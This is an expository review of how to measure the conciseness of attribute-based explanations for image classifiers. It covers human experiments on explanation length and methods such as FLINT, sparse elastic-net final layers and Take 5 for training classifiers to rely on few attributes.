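The effective number changes smoothly when a contribution changes slightly, whereas a threshold count can jump by one. But it does not identify which attributes to show, and a person cannot inspect a fractional number of attributes, such as 3.9. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls the entropy measure computationally convenient but cautions that it may not match how people think of complexity.

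Several choices that look like details also change the result:

- Hurley and Rickard include an entropy measure whose shares come from squared contributions. Squaring favours the largest contribution, and the jay's effective number falls from 3.9 to 2.1.
- The order of averaging matters. If one photograph has an effective number of 1 and another has 9, the mean is 5. Averaging the two entropies first and then converting the average gives 3.
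- Averaging the contributions themselves can lengthen an explanation. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations that each rely on a single feature, but not the same one. Each has an entropy of 0, while their average relies on both features equally and has the highest entropy possible for two.

Parekh and colleagues also use an entropy when they train FLINT, but they calculate the shares from the activations alone, without the weights. They do this with softmax, which gives every attribute a positive share, even an inactive one. If one of ten attributes has an activation of 4.0 and the other nine have none, the effective number from this formula is about 2, although only one attribute is active. A low training entropy therefore cannot replace a count of the attributes in the finished explanations.

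The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income or wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute contributions of a classifier's inputs. With d contributions sorted from smallest to largest, the formula is

G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (u₍ₖ₎ / total) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

where u₍ₖ₎ is now the k-th smallest contribution. With ten attributes, the largest contribution is multiplied by 0.05, the next by 0.15, the next by 0.25, and so on. The jay's sum is

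4.0 × 0.05 + 2.0 × 0.15 + 1.0 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 1.18

so G = 1 − 2 × 1.18 / 8.0 = 0.705. A higher value means a more concentrated explanation, the opposite direction from all the counts above.

Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini index because it was the only one of their fifteen measures to meet all six of their criteria for sparsity. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that the PQ Index also meets all six. But two of these criteria are wrong for counting what a person must inspect. The "Babies" criterion says that adding a zero to the set must raise its sparsity. If the bird classifier's dictionary gained 90 attributes that contribute nothing to "jay", the Gini index would rise from 0.705 to 0.97, although the reader would still have the same seven contributions to inspect. The "Cloning" criterion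 says that duplicating the whole set must leave its sparsity unchanged. The Gini index therefore gives 0.5 both when one attribute out of two is in use and when fifty equally strong attributes out of a hundred are.

This effect can be large, as in one of Chalasani and colleagues' datasets, which describes each mushroom by 22 properties. The model receives each possible value of each property as a separate input, making 120 inputs in all, of which at most 22 can be non-zero for any one mushroom. A model that relied equally on all 22 properties would have the least concise explanation possible and still score 1 − 22/120 = 0.82. Chalasani and colleagues recognise that such data gives high values to begin with, so they mainly compare how far each training method raises the index above that of an ordinarily trained model.

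Multiplying 1 − G by d turns the index into a number of attributes that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. It gives 22 for the evenly used mushroom properties, and 2.95 for the jay whether the dictionary has ten attributes or a hundred. The conversion also makes published differences in the index easier to picture. Working with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Chalasani and colleagues trained the classifier on images altered to mislead it, which raised the average index by 0.06. This is equivalent to about 47 fewer equally contributing pixels per image.

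The index is best computed from the formula, because the explanation Chalasani and colleagues give with it contains two slips. They write that a single non-zero value gives an index of 1.0, but the formula gives 1 − 1/d for d attributes, or 0.9 for ten. They also describe the index as an area on a graph, but that area is half the formula's value and would make the jay's index 0.35.

### Where zero lies

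Every count that uses activations depends on what an activation of zero means. In FLINT, an attribute's activation is zero when the attribute is absent. De Santis et al. and Srivastava et al. instead shift and rescale each attribute's score so that its average over the training images is zero. An absent attribute then has a negative activation, so it contributes to the class score.

Suppose the acorn attribute has an average activation of 0.5 over the training images, and someone subtracts 0.5 from its activation in every image so that the average becomes zero. Its activation in the jay photograph changes from 0 to −0.5, and with a weight of 2.0 it now contributes −1.0 to the score of "jay". Adding a constant of 1.0 to that score cancels the change, so the score is still 6.0. The same constant works for every other photograph, so the classifier makes the same decisions as before.

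However, every count changes except the number of non-zero weights. The acorn now has a relevance of −0.25, which raises the relative-threshold count at 0.2 from 3 to 4. The coverage count at 95% rises from 5 to 6, and the active count from 9 to 10. If all ten attributes were shifted in this way, nearly all of them would be active in nearly every photograph, because few photographs match the training average exactly.

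Both choices of zero are valid. Measuring from absence shows which attributes the classifier detected in the photograph, while measuring from the average shows how the photograph differs from a typical one, including what it lacks. But a model that measures from the average can have a higher count than one that measures from absence, even when the two compute identical scores.

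## Why fewer attributes should help people, and what experiments show

The designers of FLINT and VLG-CBM aimed for short lists because they expected people to find them easier to inspect. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking an attribute takes time, so a longer list takes longer to read.
2. Any check can go wrong, so a longer list gives the reader more chances to make a mistake.
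3. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so they cannot combine a long list into one judgement.
4. Therefore, people understand a decision better when the list is shorter.

The conclusion that fewer attributes should help people also depends on assuming that a shorter list omits nothing useful and that understanding is a single thing. Researchers have to measure understanding through tasks, such as predicting the model's output or noticing its mistakes, and they often also record speed and satisfaction. A shorter list could improve one of these measures without improving another.

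### Checking 8, 16 or 32 attributes

Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose explanation of "bedroom" had 37 attributes, ran the experiment most directly relevant to the first two premises. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

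Each participant saw photographs of places such as shops, towns and homes. A classifier had assigned each photograph to one of four scene classes, which were labelled only by letters on the screen. A list of attributes appeared next to the photograph, and the participant ticked every attribute they could see. After every tick, the computer updated each class's score, which was the sum of the ticked attributes' weights for that class. The participant then chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted.

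Three groups worked with 8, 16 and 32 attributes, respectively. A fourth group saw no attributes, but for each class it saw ten photographs that the model had assigned to that class.

| | 8 attributes | 16 attributes | 32 attributes | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Recall (share of the attributes present that participants ticked) | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
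| Accuracy at predicting the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The times support the first premise. Going from 8 to 16 attributes added 10.1 seconds, or about 1.3 seconds per attribute, and going from 16 to 32 added 18.7 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds per attribute. Time grew almost linearly, and everything other than checking attributes took roughly eight seconds. If this trend continued, a person would need more than two minutes to check the 112 attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird model. The participants were looking for ordinary things with familiar names, so a list of unnamed attributes would probably take longer.

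Participants in the 32-attribute group judged five photographs each, while those in the other groups judged ten. Ramaswamy and colleagues shortened the task because judging all ten with 32 attributes was too long and overwhelming. That decision is also informal evidence for the first premise, although it gave this group less practice and less time to get tired.

The second premise follows from simple probability. If a reader judges each attribute correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability of judging every attribute in a list correctly is about 0.66 for 8 attributes (0.95⁸), 0.44 for 16 and 0.19 for 32.

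In the experiment, the individual checks also became less reliable, with recall falling from 71.7% to 56.8%. It isn't clear how much of this fall comes from the length of the list, because the longer lists also contained different attributes. The short list on the practice screen included attributes like wall, sky, floor and tree. The 32-attribute list also included ashcan, spotlight, bucket and pedestal, which are easy to overlook in a list of any length. A cleaner test would have participants check the same eight attributes twice, once on their own and once among 24 others.

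Recall also does not count false alarms, so someone who ticked every box would have a recall of 100%. Because Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how often participants ticked attributes that were absent, the total number of errors per photograph is unknown.

### How many items people can hold in mind

The third premise comes from psychology. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which holds the information they are currently using. If each attribute is one item, a list of more than about seven should be too long to hold in mind at once.

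But one item can contain several pieces of information. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Psychologists call such groups chunks, and which chunks a person can form depends on what they already know. An experienced birdwatcher might remember a red crown, a straight bill and a stiff tail as one familiar pattern, while a beginner has to remember three separate things, so the same list could exceed the beginner's limit but not the birdwatcher's.

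A memory limit also matters only if the reader has to remember the list. In the experiment on scenes, the list stayed on the screen and the computer did the adding, so participants could judge one attribute, tick the box and forget it. Miller's limit of seven items is therefore no particular reason to expect trouble with 8 attributes, or even 32, in this experiment. The limit should matter much more when readers have to combine the attributes in their heads.

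Lage and colleagues say that only experiments with actual explanations can answer questions such as "how sparse?" and "how long?". They ran theirs with decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. To stop participants from relying on what they already knew, they invented a system that recommended meals to aliens and another that prescribed drugs to them. Each question was about a different alien. One rule in the meal version was:

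calm, or nodding and sunny → spices, or vegetables and grains

In one of the rules that Lage and colleagues used, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding while the weather is sunny, will be satisfied with spices or with a combination of vegetables and grains. They wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time: the number of lines and terms per line, the number of newly defined concepts, or how often the same condition appeared in different lines. Participants had to predict a recommendation, verify one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

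Newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated conditions did, and the pattern was similar across tasks and in both the meal and drug versions. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports similar experiments in more detail. Greater complexity generally made people slower and less satisfied, and extra lines slowed them most. Accuracy changed much less. It tended to fall slightly as explanations got longer, and may have risen when the rules introduced new concepts. People seem to have dealt with harder explanations mainly by taking more time.

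Participants in the scene experiment also took more time, but they still missed more attributes. The results probably differ because extra time protects accuracy only when each check is easy. A participant who reads that the weather is sunny can be certain that "sunny" applies, but one who searches a photograph for a bucket can look carefully and still miss it.

The result for new concepts also matters for lists of attributes, because a list can be shortened by bundling several familiar attributes into a new one. For example, "type A head and tail" could replace "red crown", "straight bill" and "stiff tail". This shortens the list by two items, but the reader has to learn what "type A" means. A short list of unfamiliar attributes could therefore take as long to use as a longer list of familiar ones.

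### Predicting the model's output

Someone who understands how a model makes decisions should be able to predict its output for a new input. In the scene experiment, people's accuracy at this task hardly depended on the number of attributes. It was 64.8% with 8 attributes and 63.6% with 32, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four classes.

This is surprising because the participants with 32 attributes missed so many of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy from the ticks, taking the class with the highest score as the participant's prediction. They had selected photographs for which perfect ticking would lead to the model's class, so every wrong prediction came from a mistake in ticking. Yet lower recall did not produce more wrong predictions.

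The sizes of the weights probably explain this. In one of the explanations with 32 attributes, "skyscraper" had a weight of −2.73, while "trade name" had a weight of −0.11 and "mountain" a weight of 0.07. A participant who overlooked the skyscraper would change the score a great deal, while one who overlooked the mountain would barely change it. If longer lists mostly add attributes with small weights, the extra mistakes people make on them are mostly harmless, and the second premise can be true without supporting the conclusion.

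The experiment was too small to show that the number of attributes makes no difference. If the standard deviations that Ramaswamy and colleagues report (between 22 and 27 percentage points for the three lists) describe differences between participants, a true gap of ten points in either direction between 8 and 32 attributes would still be consistent with the results. The fall in recall is just large enough to distinguish from this variation. People were 4.8 points more accurate with 8 attributes than with example photographs, but that difference is too small to distinguish from the variation, and they took 50% longer with the attributes.

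A larger set of experiments found a clear benefit from a short list. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with the help of a linear regression model. Its prediction, like a class score, was a sum of products. Its inputs were facts about each apartment, such as the number of bathrooms, so participants did not have to detect anything.

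The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two features, bathrooms and square footage, and others used a model with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and half saw only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues selected apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

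Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than even people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results.

The third premise seems to apply here. To predict the two-feature model, a participant had to multiply two numbers by their weights and add the results to a constant. With eight features, they had to keep a running total of eight products. In the scene experiment, the computer added up the scores for participants. That could explain why a short list helped with apartments but not noticeably with scenes, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

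People who were better at predicting the model's output did not make better use of it. The model's price estimates were more accurate than the participants' own, so people would have done well to follow them closely. Yet participants who saw two weights followed the model no more closely than those who saw eight features and no weights, even though in the first experiment they rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The group that saw eight weights again did worst, straying furthest from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments and making the largest errors in their own estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this group's problems in an analysis they had not planned, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

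### When a list is too short to help

Two weights were enough in the apartment experiment because they described the whole two-feature model, but shortening an explanation usually leaves something out. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested how this omission affects readers.

Shen and colleagues studied rationales, the words in a text that a language model selects as the basis for its decision. Researchers usually train such models to select as few words as possible. Shen and colleagues instead built a model called LimitedInk that selects a fixed share of the text, and used it to shorten 100 film reviews to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of their words. They also selected random words at each length for comparison. Both methods favoured continuous phrases over scattered words.

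Participants saw only the selected words, with dots in place of the rest, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. The model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, so a correct guess was also a correct prediction of the model's output. Shen and colleagues divided the 110 participants into ten groups so that nobody saw the same review at two lengths and pieced it together.

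With 10% of the words, participants were right 61% of the time when the model had chosen the words and 63% of the time when the words were random. The model's selection became useful only at greater lengths. The following scores combine how many reviews of a class people identified with how often they were right when they chose that class (the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1):

| Share of words shown | Model's words, negative reviews | Random words, negative reviews | Model's words, positive reviews | Random words, positive reviews |
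|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of extra words starts to level off at about 40% of the text. Most earlier methods selected 10% to 30% of each review in the same collection.

The comparison at 10% is best read as a tie. Shen and colleagues support the comparison with a significance test, but the test compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. The standard deviations they report for these answers, 0.71 and 0.54, are also too large, because answers coded only as 1 or 2 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.5. Still, a tie with random words is a poor result for an explanation, and the improvement at greater lengths doesn't depend on this test.

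One reason for the poor result is that words depend on their context. Shen and colleagues give the example of a selection that includes "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it. A model can learn to classify reviews from such fragments, but a person reads them with their ordinary meaning and so may need a longer selection than the model does.

Attributes that add up without interacting should have this problem less, since removing one does not change the meaning of another. Someone who reads a list of attributes can normally also see the whole photograph. The experiment also covers only one kind of text and one way of selecting words, so its 40% cannot be converted into a number of attributes. But the experiment does disprove the general rule that the shortest explanation is the easiest to understand.

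Other research also suggests that more detail can sometimes help. Lage and colleagues review a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. Two other studies in the review found that larger models can sometimes be easier to interpret. Lage and colleagues also mention that a longer explanation might push people into slower, more careful thinking.

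### Noticing the model's mistakes

An explanation should ideally help people notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with two unusual apartments at the end of each session. Both had one bedroom, but the first had two bathrooms and the second, which they had made up, had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions were much too high.

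In both the first and second experiments, people who could see the weights corrected the model less on the three-bathroom apartment than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction. People who had no model did best on that apartment.

These results compare visible weights with hidden ones, so they do not show whether two weights are better than eight for catching mistakes. But they show that a short, faithful explanation can fail at this task. The two-feature model had only two weights, and they described its computation exactly. Neither was for bedrooms, so to notice the problem, people had to think of a feature that wasn't listed.

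Two further experiments suggest that the problem was attention. In the third, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who read a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights had overloaded people with information and made them overlook the strange layout.

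A more recent experiment used much longer lists of attributes. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, showed 50 people 30 bird photographs each. Each photograph came with the attributes that a concept bottleneck model had used, up to 70. A number next to each attribute gave its contribution, in green if it supported the model's decision and in red if it opposed it. Participants judged from the attributes whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). The photographs and explanations came from a pool of 100 images, each explained by eight models.

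Panousis and Marcos call a model's average rating "trust" and compare it with the model's other properties. Across the eight models, trust had a correlation of 0.94 with precision, the share of listed attributes that human annotators had also marked as present. Its correlation with sparsity, the share of the dictionary that the explanation left out, was only 0.63, which could be due to chance with so few models. Trust tended to be lower for more accurate models, but this correlation (−0.47) could also be due to chance.

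One of their examples shows why precision might matter more than length. For a photograph of a cactus wren, one model listed 12 attributes, 6 of them correct, while another listed 27, only 2 of them correct. A reader who checks the second list against the photograph has a more obvious reason than its length to reject it, since nearly everything on it is wrong.

The highest correlation, 0.97, was with Clarity, a measure that combines sparsity, precision and accuracy. In a regression that included both Clarity and sparsity, sparsity no longer predicted trust. Panousis and Marcos conclude that the number of attributes on the screen did not alone drive people's ratings. Because sparsity is part of Clarity, however, holding Clarity constant removes some of the effect of sparsity, which weakens this evidence.

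The models also fall into two groups. Those with a component trained to recognise the bird attributes had an average trust of 0.79, while those that relied on a general-purpose model of images and text averaged −0.03. Because the eight points form two clusters, any property that differs between the clusters will correlate strongly with trust. Shortening the lists of a single model would be a better test of the effect of length.

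People can also trust a model without noticing its mistakes. Panousis and Marcos do not report whether participants rated correct decisions higher than incorrect ones, and a model could earn a rating of 2 for every photograph, including the ones it gets wrong. In a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, as described by Lage and colleagues, very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but reduced trust.

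### Is 32 the limit?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from their experiment that explanations should have no more than 32 attributes, based partly on participants' stated preferences. Participants chose between explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attributes. A chart showed them the fidelity at each length. Longer explanations had higher fidelity, so participants had to weigh fidelity against the extra reading.

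The most popular choice was 16 attributes, which 33% of participants chose. Another 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32, and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for the shortest option. Some participants described a trade-off. One preferred 16 because fidelity seemed to improve little beyond that. These choices therefore depended partly on the chart, and more people would probably have chosen four attributes if the method had reached high fidelity with four.

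These preferences support some limit, but not 32 specifically, since about 73% of participants wanted 16 attributes or fewer. The ticking task doesn't establish 32 as the limit either, because nobody did it with 64 attributes. Recall fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 attributes and by only 4.2 points between 16 and 32, so it showed no sudden breakdown near 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations than the general public.

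The limit of 32 applies to how many attributes a person can search for, because participants had to look for every attribute on a list that covered four classes, including attributes that were not in the photograph. On the practice screen, only a wall, a floor and a person were present. The limit is weak evidence of how many contributions a person can read once the model has detected the attributes.

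Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their limit with methods that use hundreds or thousands of attributes. The contrast is fair if all those attributes contribute to each decision and the reader has to check every one. But a method that has a dictionary of 1,000 attributes and lists only the five that mattered for one photograph is well within the limit.

The best length depends on what the reader wants to do. Shorter lists are reliably faster to use, by a little over a second for each familiar attribute in the scene experiment. They also tend to be more satisfying, although few people chose the shortest list when it had lower fidelity. The case for a short list is strong when readers have to predict the model by doing the arithmetic themselves, since two terms worked much better than eight. When a computer does the arithmetic, there is no good evidence that 8 attributes are better than 32.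 None of these experiments shows that a shorter list helps people notice the model's mistakes. Having people form their own opinion first, or pointing out what was unusual about the case, did help them notice mistakes.

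## Training a classifier to decide on few attributes

If a classifier was not trained to use few attributes, a list of only its largest contributions can omit much of the evidence for a decision. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry kept only the ten largest weights for each class in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. When they instead removed those ten and kept all the others, accuracy was still 55.2%, so a reader of the top ten would have missed evidence almost as strong as the evidence on the list.

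The alternative is to train the classifier, or at least its last layer, so that few attributes matter. Methods differ in what they restrict, and a model with a low attribute count by one measure can have a very high count by another, as VLG-CBM did on ImageNet.

### Training a classifier and its interpreter together

FLINT, from Parekh and colleagues, trains a predictor and an interpreter at the same time. The predictor, an ordinary deep classifier, makes the decisions. In the interpreter, a small network of about three layers turns the outputs of one or two of the predictor's later hidden layers into attribute activations, and a table of weights turns the activations into class scores. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the photograph from the activations alone.

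Parekh and colleagues adjust all these parts to minimise one sum:

total loss = prediction loss + β × output-fidelity loss + γ × input-reconstruction loss + δ × conciseness-diversity loss

The prediction loss is low when the predictor gives the true class a high probability. The other terms concern the interpreter, and β, γ and δ are their weights.

The output-fidelity loss for one photograph is −Σ g꜀ ln f꜀, where f꜀ is the predictor's probability for class c and g꜀ is the interpreter's. Suppose the predictor gives "jay" 0.7 and "magpie" 0.3. An interpreter that copies these probabilities has a loss of 0.61, while one that gives "jay" 1.0 has a loss of 0.36. The printed formula therefore rewards matching the predictor's class, which is what fidelity measures, more than matching how close its decision was.

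The input-reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the photograph and the decoder's version of it. Removing this penalty left most of FLINT's attributes without a consistent pattern.

The conciseness-diversity loss is what shortens the lists. For a batch, meaning a group of photographs that the computer processes together, it is

Σ H(φ(x)) − H(φ̄) + η × Σ ‖φ(x)‖₁

Here φ(x) is the set of activations for photograph x, φ̄ is their average over the batch, and H is the entropy after softmax. Lowering the entropy for each photograph makes one or a few attributes dominate. But a network could achieve that by using the same attribute for everything, as the first row of this invented example shows:

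| Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Entropy of each photograph | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.09 | 0.69 |

Both rows are equally concise, but only the second uses different attributes for different photographs. Training favours the second row because the loss subtracts the entropy of the average.

Parekh and colleagues also want this term to stop each class from having attributes of its own. It can only partly do so, because with ten classes and 24 attributes, giving every class two or three of its own would spread the activations about as evenly as sharing them would.

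The L1 penalty, ‖φ(x)‖₁, is the sum of the activations. FLINT needs it because the entropy is computed from a softmax, which depends only on the differences between activations. Activations of 104 and 100 therefore have the same entropy as activations of 4 and 0, even though both attributes are strongly active in the first pair. The L1 penalty is 204 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Parekh and colleagues report that training often went badly when nothing limited the size of the activations.

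Training also went badly when every loss term was included from the start. So they make the first two passes through the training images with only the prediction and reconstruction losses, then add output fidelity in the third pass and conciseness and diversity in the fourth.

To check the effect, Parekh and colleagues plotted the relative-threshold count for FLINT and SENN at a range of thresholds. FLINT's count was far lower on all four image sets. At low thresholds, SENN's explanations included most of its dictionary. They also trained the sketch model with several strengths of L1 penalty, with and without the entropy terms. The entropy terms reduced the count by close to one attribute per explanation, which is a large reduction on the sketches, where similar models averaged fewer than two attributes with a relevance above 0.2.

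In a survey, 20 people judged descriptions of FLINT's attributes. The results are reasonable evidence that people can recognise the patterns, particularly since Parekh and colleagues made the wrong descriptions harder to spot by relating them to the classes shown. But they chose the attributes and wrote the descriptions themselves, and they did not include attributes from another method for comparison. Participants also did not have to use a list of attributes to understand a decision, so the survey did not test whether FLINT's short lists help.

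FLINT also limits only the interpreter to a few attributes. The predictor can still use all its hidden values when it chooses a class.

### Removing weights from the final layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry restrict the part of the network that decides. They freeze the hidden layers of a finished classifier and replace its final layer with one that has few non-zero weights. To find those weights w, they minimise

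prediction loss + λ × [α × Σ |w| + (1 − α) × ½ Σ w²]

The part in square brackets is the elastic net. λ sets its strength, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two sums.

Penalizing the sum of absolute weights makes some weights exactly zero, because the sum falls by 0.1 whether a weight drops from 2.1 to 2.0 or from 0.1 to 0. Half the sum of squared weights falls by 0.205 in the first case but only 0.005 in the second, so penalizing it alone would leave many tiny weights in place.

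The squared sum matters when attributes overlap. Suppose two nearly identical attributes need a combined weight of 2. The absolute sum is 2 however the weight is split. The squared sum, with its factor of one half, is 2 if one attribute has all the weight and 1 if both have equal weight, so it favours keeping both. Keeping both makes the choice between them less arbitrary but the list longer. For short lists, α should be close to 1, and Schrodi and colleagues set it to 0.99 in their models.

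A designer rarely knows the right λ in advance. Wong and colleagues start with a value so high that every weight is zero and lower it step by step, which produces a series of layers from all-zero to dense. Their software does this for ImageNet within hours on one graphics processor. They then take the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within 5% of the best.

On ImageNet, sparse layers of this kind used about 20 to 30 attributes per class instead of 2,048. The selected layer was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the original. Keeping only its ten largest weights per class gave 69.8% accuracy, while keeping only the remaining weights gave 10.8%. Showing only the ten largest weights is therefore much safer after sparse training than before it.

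Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could follow the result. They showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pictures of five randomly chosen attributes that a layer used for a class, with their weights but without the class name. The worker picked which of three photographs best matched the attributes. A choice was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Over 1,000 tasks, people were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original one, where guessing would give 33.3%.

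Everyone saw five attributes, either from a layer that uses a few dozen or from one that uses thousands, so this test does not compare a short list with a long one. Five attributes seem to be a useful sample of the sparse layer but nearly useless for understanding the dense one. The sparse layer may also have kept attributes with clearer pictures, which would help people regardless of how many attributes the layer uses.

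Inspecting a small number of weights can also reveal a problem that testers were not looking for. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to a language model that other researchers had trained to stop treating mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of a toxic comment. They then looked at the words behind its attributes for non-toxic comments and found that 43% were identity terms. The model had apparently learned to treat such terms as evidence that a comment was harmless.

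To confirm this, they added "christianity" to toxic comments that the model had classified correctly. In three printed examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, below the cut-off of 0.5. These comments were already close to the cut-off, so the changed verdicts make the effect look larger than it was, but the drop in scores supports the inference from the word lists.

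### Selecting attributes for each photograph

A penalty on weights applies equally to every photograph, even though an attribute can be essential in one and absent from another. Schrodi and colleagues therefore add a step that selects attributes separately for each input.

Non-negative matrix factorisation breaks the hidden values of an already trained classifier down into recurring patterns, and each pattern becomes an attribute. An attribute's score for a photograph is the cosine similarity between the pattern and the photograph's hidden values, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely their directions match. These scores are rarely exactly zero, so the model needs a separate step to switch attributes off.

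The selector sits between the scores and a final layer trained with the elastic net. Schrodi and colleagues compared three versions of the selector, all of which learn an offset for each attribute during training. The table shows what each version outputs for four invented scores, all with an offset of 0.10.

| Version | Rule | 0.50 becomes | 0.30 becomes | 0.12 becomes | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
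| ReLU | Subtract the offset and replace negative results with zero | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | Keep the score unchanged if it exceeds the offset, otherwise set it to zero | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | Subtract the offset and keep the k largest results | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU and JumpReLU need an extra penalty, because offsets near zero would let almost every score through. For ReLU, Schrodi and colleagues apply an elastic net to the selected scores, which pushes them to be both few and small. For JumpReLU, they penalise the number of scores that remain. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient for training, so they use an approximate gradient instead. TopK needs no penalty, since k sets the number of scores directly.

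ReLU and JumpReLU can keep more attributes for a complicated photograph than for a simple one, whereas TopK keeps k for both. But TopK is easier to control, because only k affects how many attributes are active. With ReLU and JumpReLU, that number also changes when the designer adjusts the penalty on the final layer's weights or the dropout rate.

Schrodi and colleagues designed their method to produce short lists of attributes, but early versions of their model relied too heavily on a single attribute. To counter this, they added dropout, which switches off attributes at random during training.

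The versions hardly differ in accuracy (in %):

| Model | ImageNet | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 80.9 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| Discovered attributes, no selection | 79.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 |
| With ReLU | 79.1 | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| With JumpReLU | 79.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 |
| With TopK | 79.3 | 75.0 | 51.2 |
| VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 51.7 |

Selecting attributes lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points compared with the same kind of model without selection. On ImageNet, TopK used 42 of 3,000 attributes per photograph.

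Schrodi and colleagues also asked people whether explanations from the TopK model or from Label-free CBM were easier to understand. Label-free CBM is a concept bottleneck model that takes its attributes from a language model's descriptions of the classes. The TopK model shows its attributes as pictures and Label-free CBM shows them as words, so the researchers used a model of images and text to supply the missing labels or pictures. People strongly preferred the TopK explanations.

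Length may explain little of the preference, because the lists also differed in content. For one photograph of a dog, the main attributes from Label-free CBM included "NOT wealthy person" and "police officer". The TopK model listed black and brown fur, a black dog's snout and a dog collar, but also a telephone handset. A reader could prefer the TopK list simply because most of its attributes are visible in the photograph.

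### Giving every class five attributes

Forty-two attributes are more than most people want to read, judging by the preferences that Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, aim for an average of five per class, from a dictionary of only 50. They build the model in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network with an extra term that favours attributes which respond to different places in the photograph.
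2. Choose 50 of its 2,048 attributes with an adapted elastic net that adds one at a time.
3. Fit a sparse final layer to those 50, with at most five non-zero weights per class on average.
4. Keep that layer fixed and retrain the rest of the network, so that the attributes adapt to the classes that use them.

For the extra term in step 1, the computer works out how each attribute's activity is distributed over the photograph and gives more weight to attributes that are strongly active and important for the predicted class. It then adds up the largest value at each position. If five attributes all respond to the bird's head, the total is little higher than it would be for one, but it can be much higher if they respond to separate places. Without this term, several of a class's five attributes might provide the same evidence.

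Retraining (step 4) makes the largest difference. On ImageNet, the model with 50 attributes was 44.8% accurate before retraining and 72.8% after, compared with 76.1% for the dense network. An ordinary network's attributes evidently work poorly when the classifier can use only a few of them, but retraining can recover most of the lost accuracy.

Norrenbrock and colleagues justify using five attributes per class by Miller's limit on memory, but their accuracy results are a better argument. Accuracy changed little as they reduced the number of attributes, until they used fewer than five per class.

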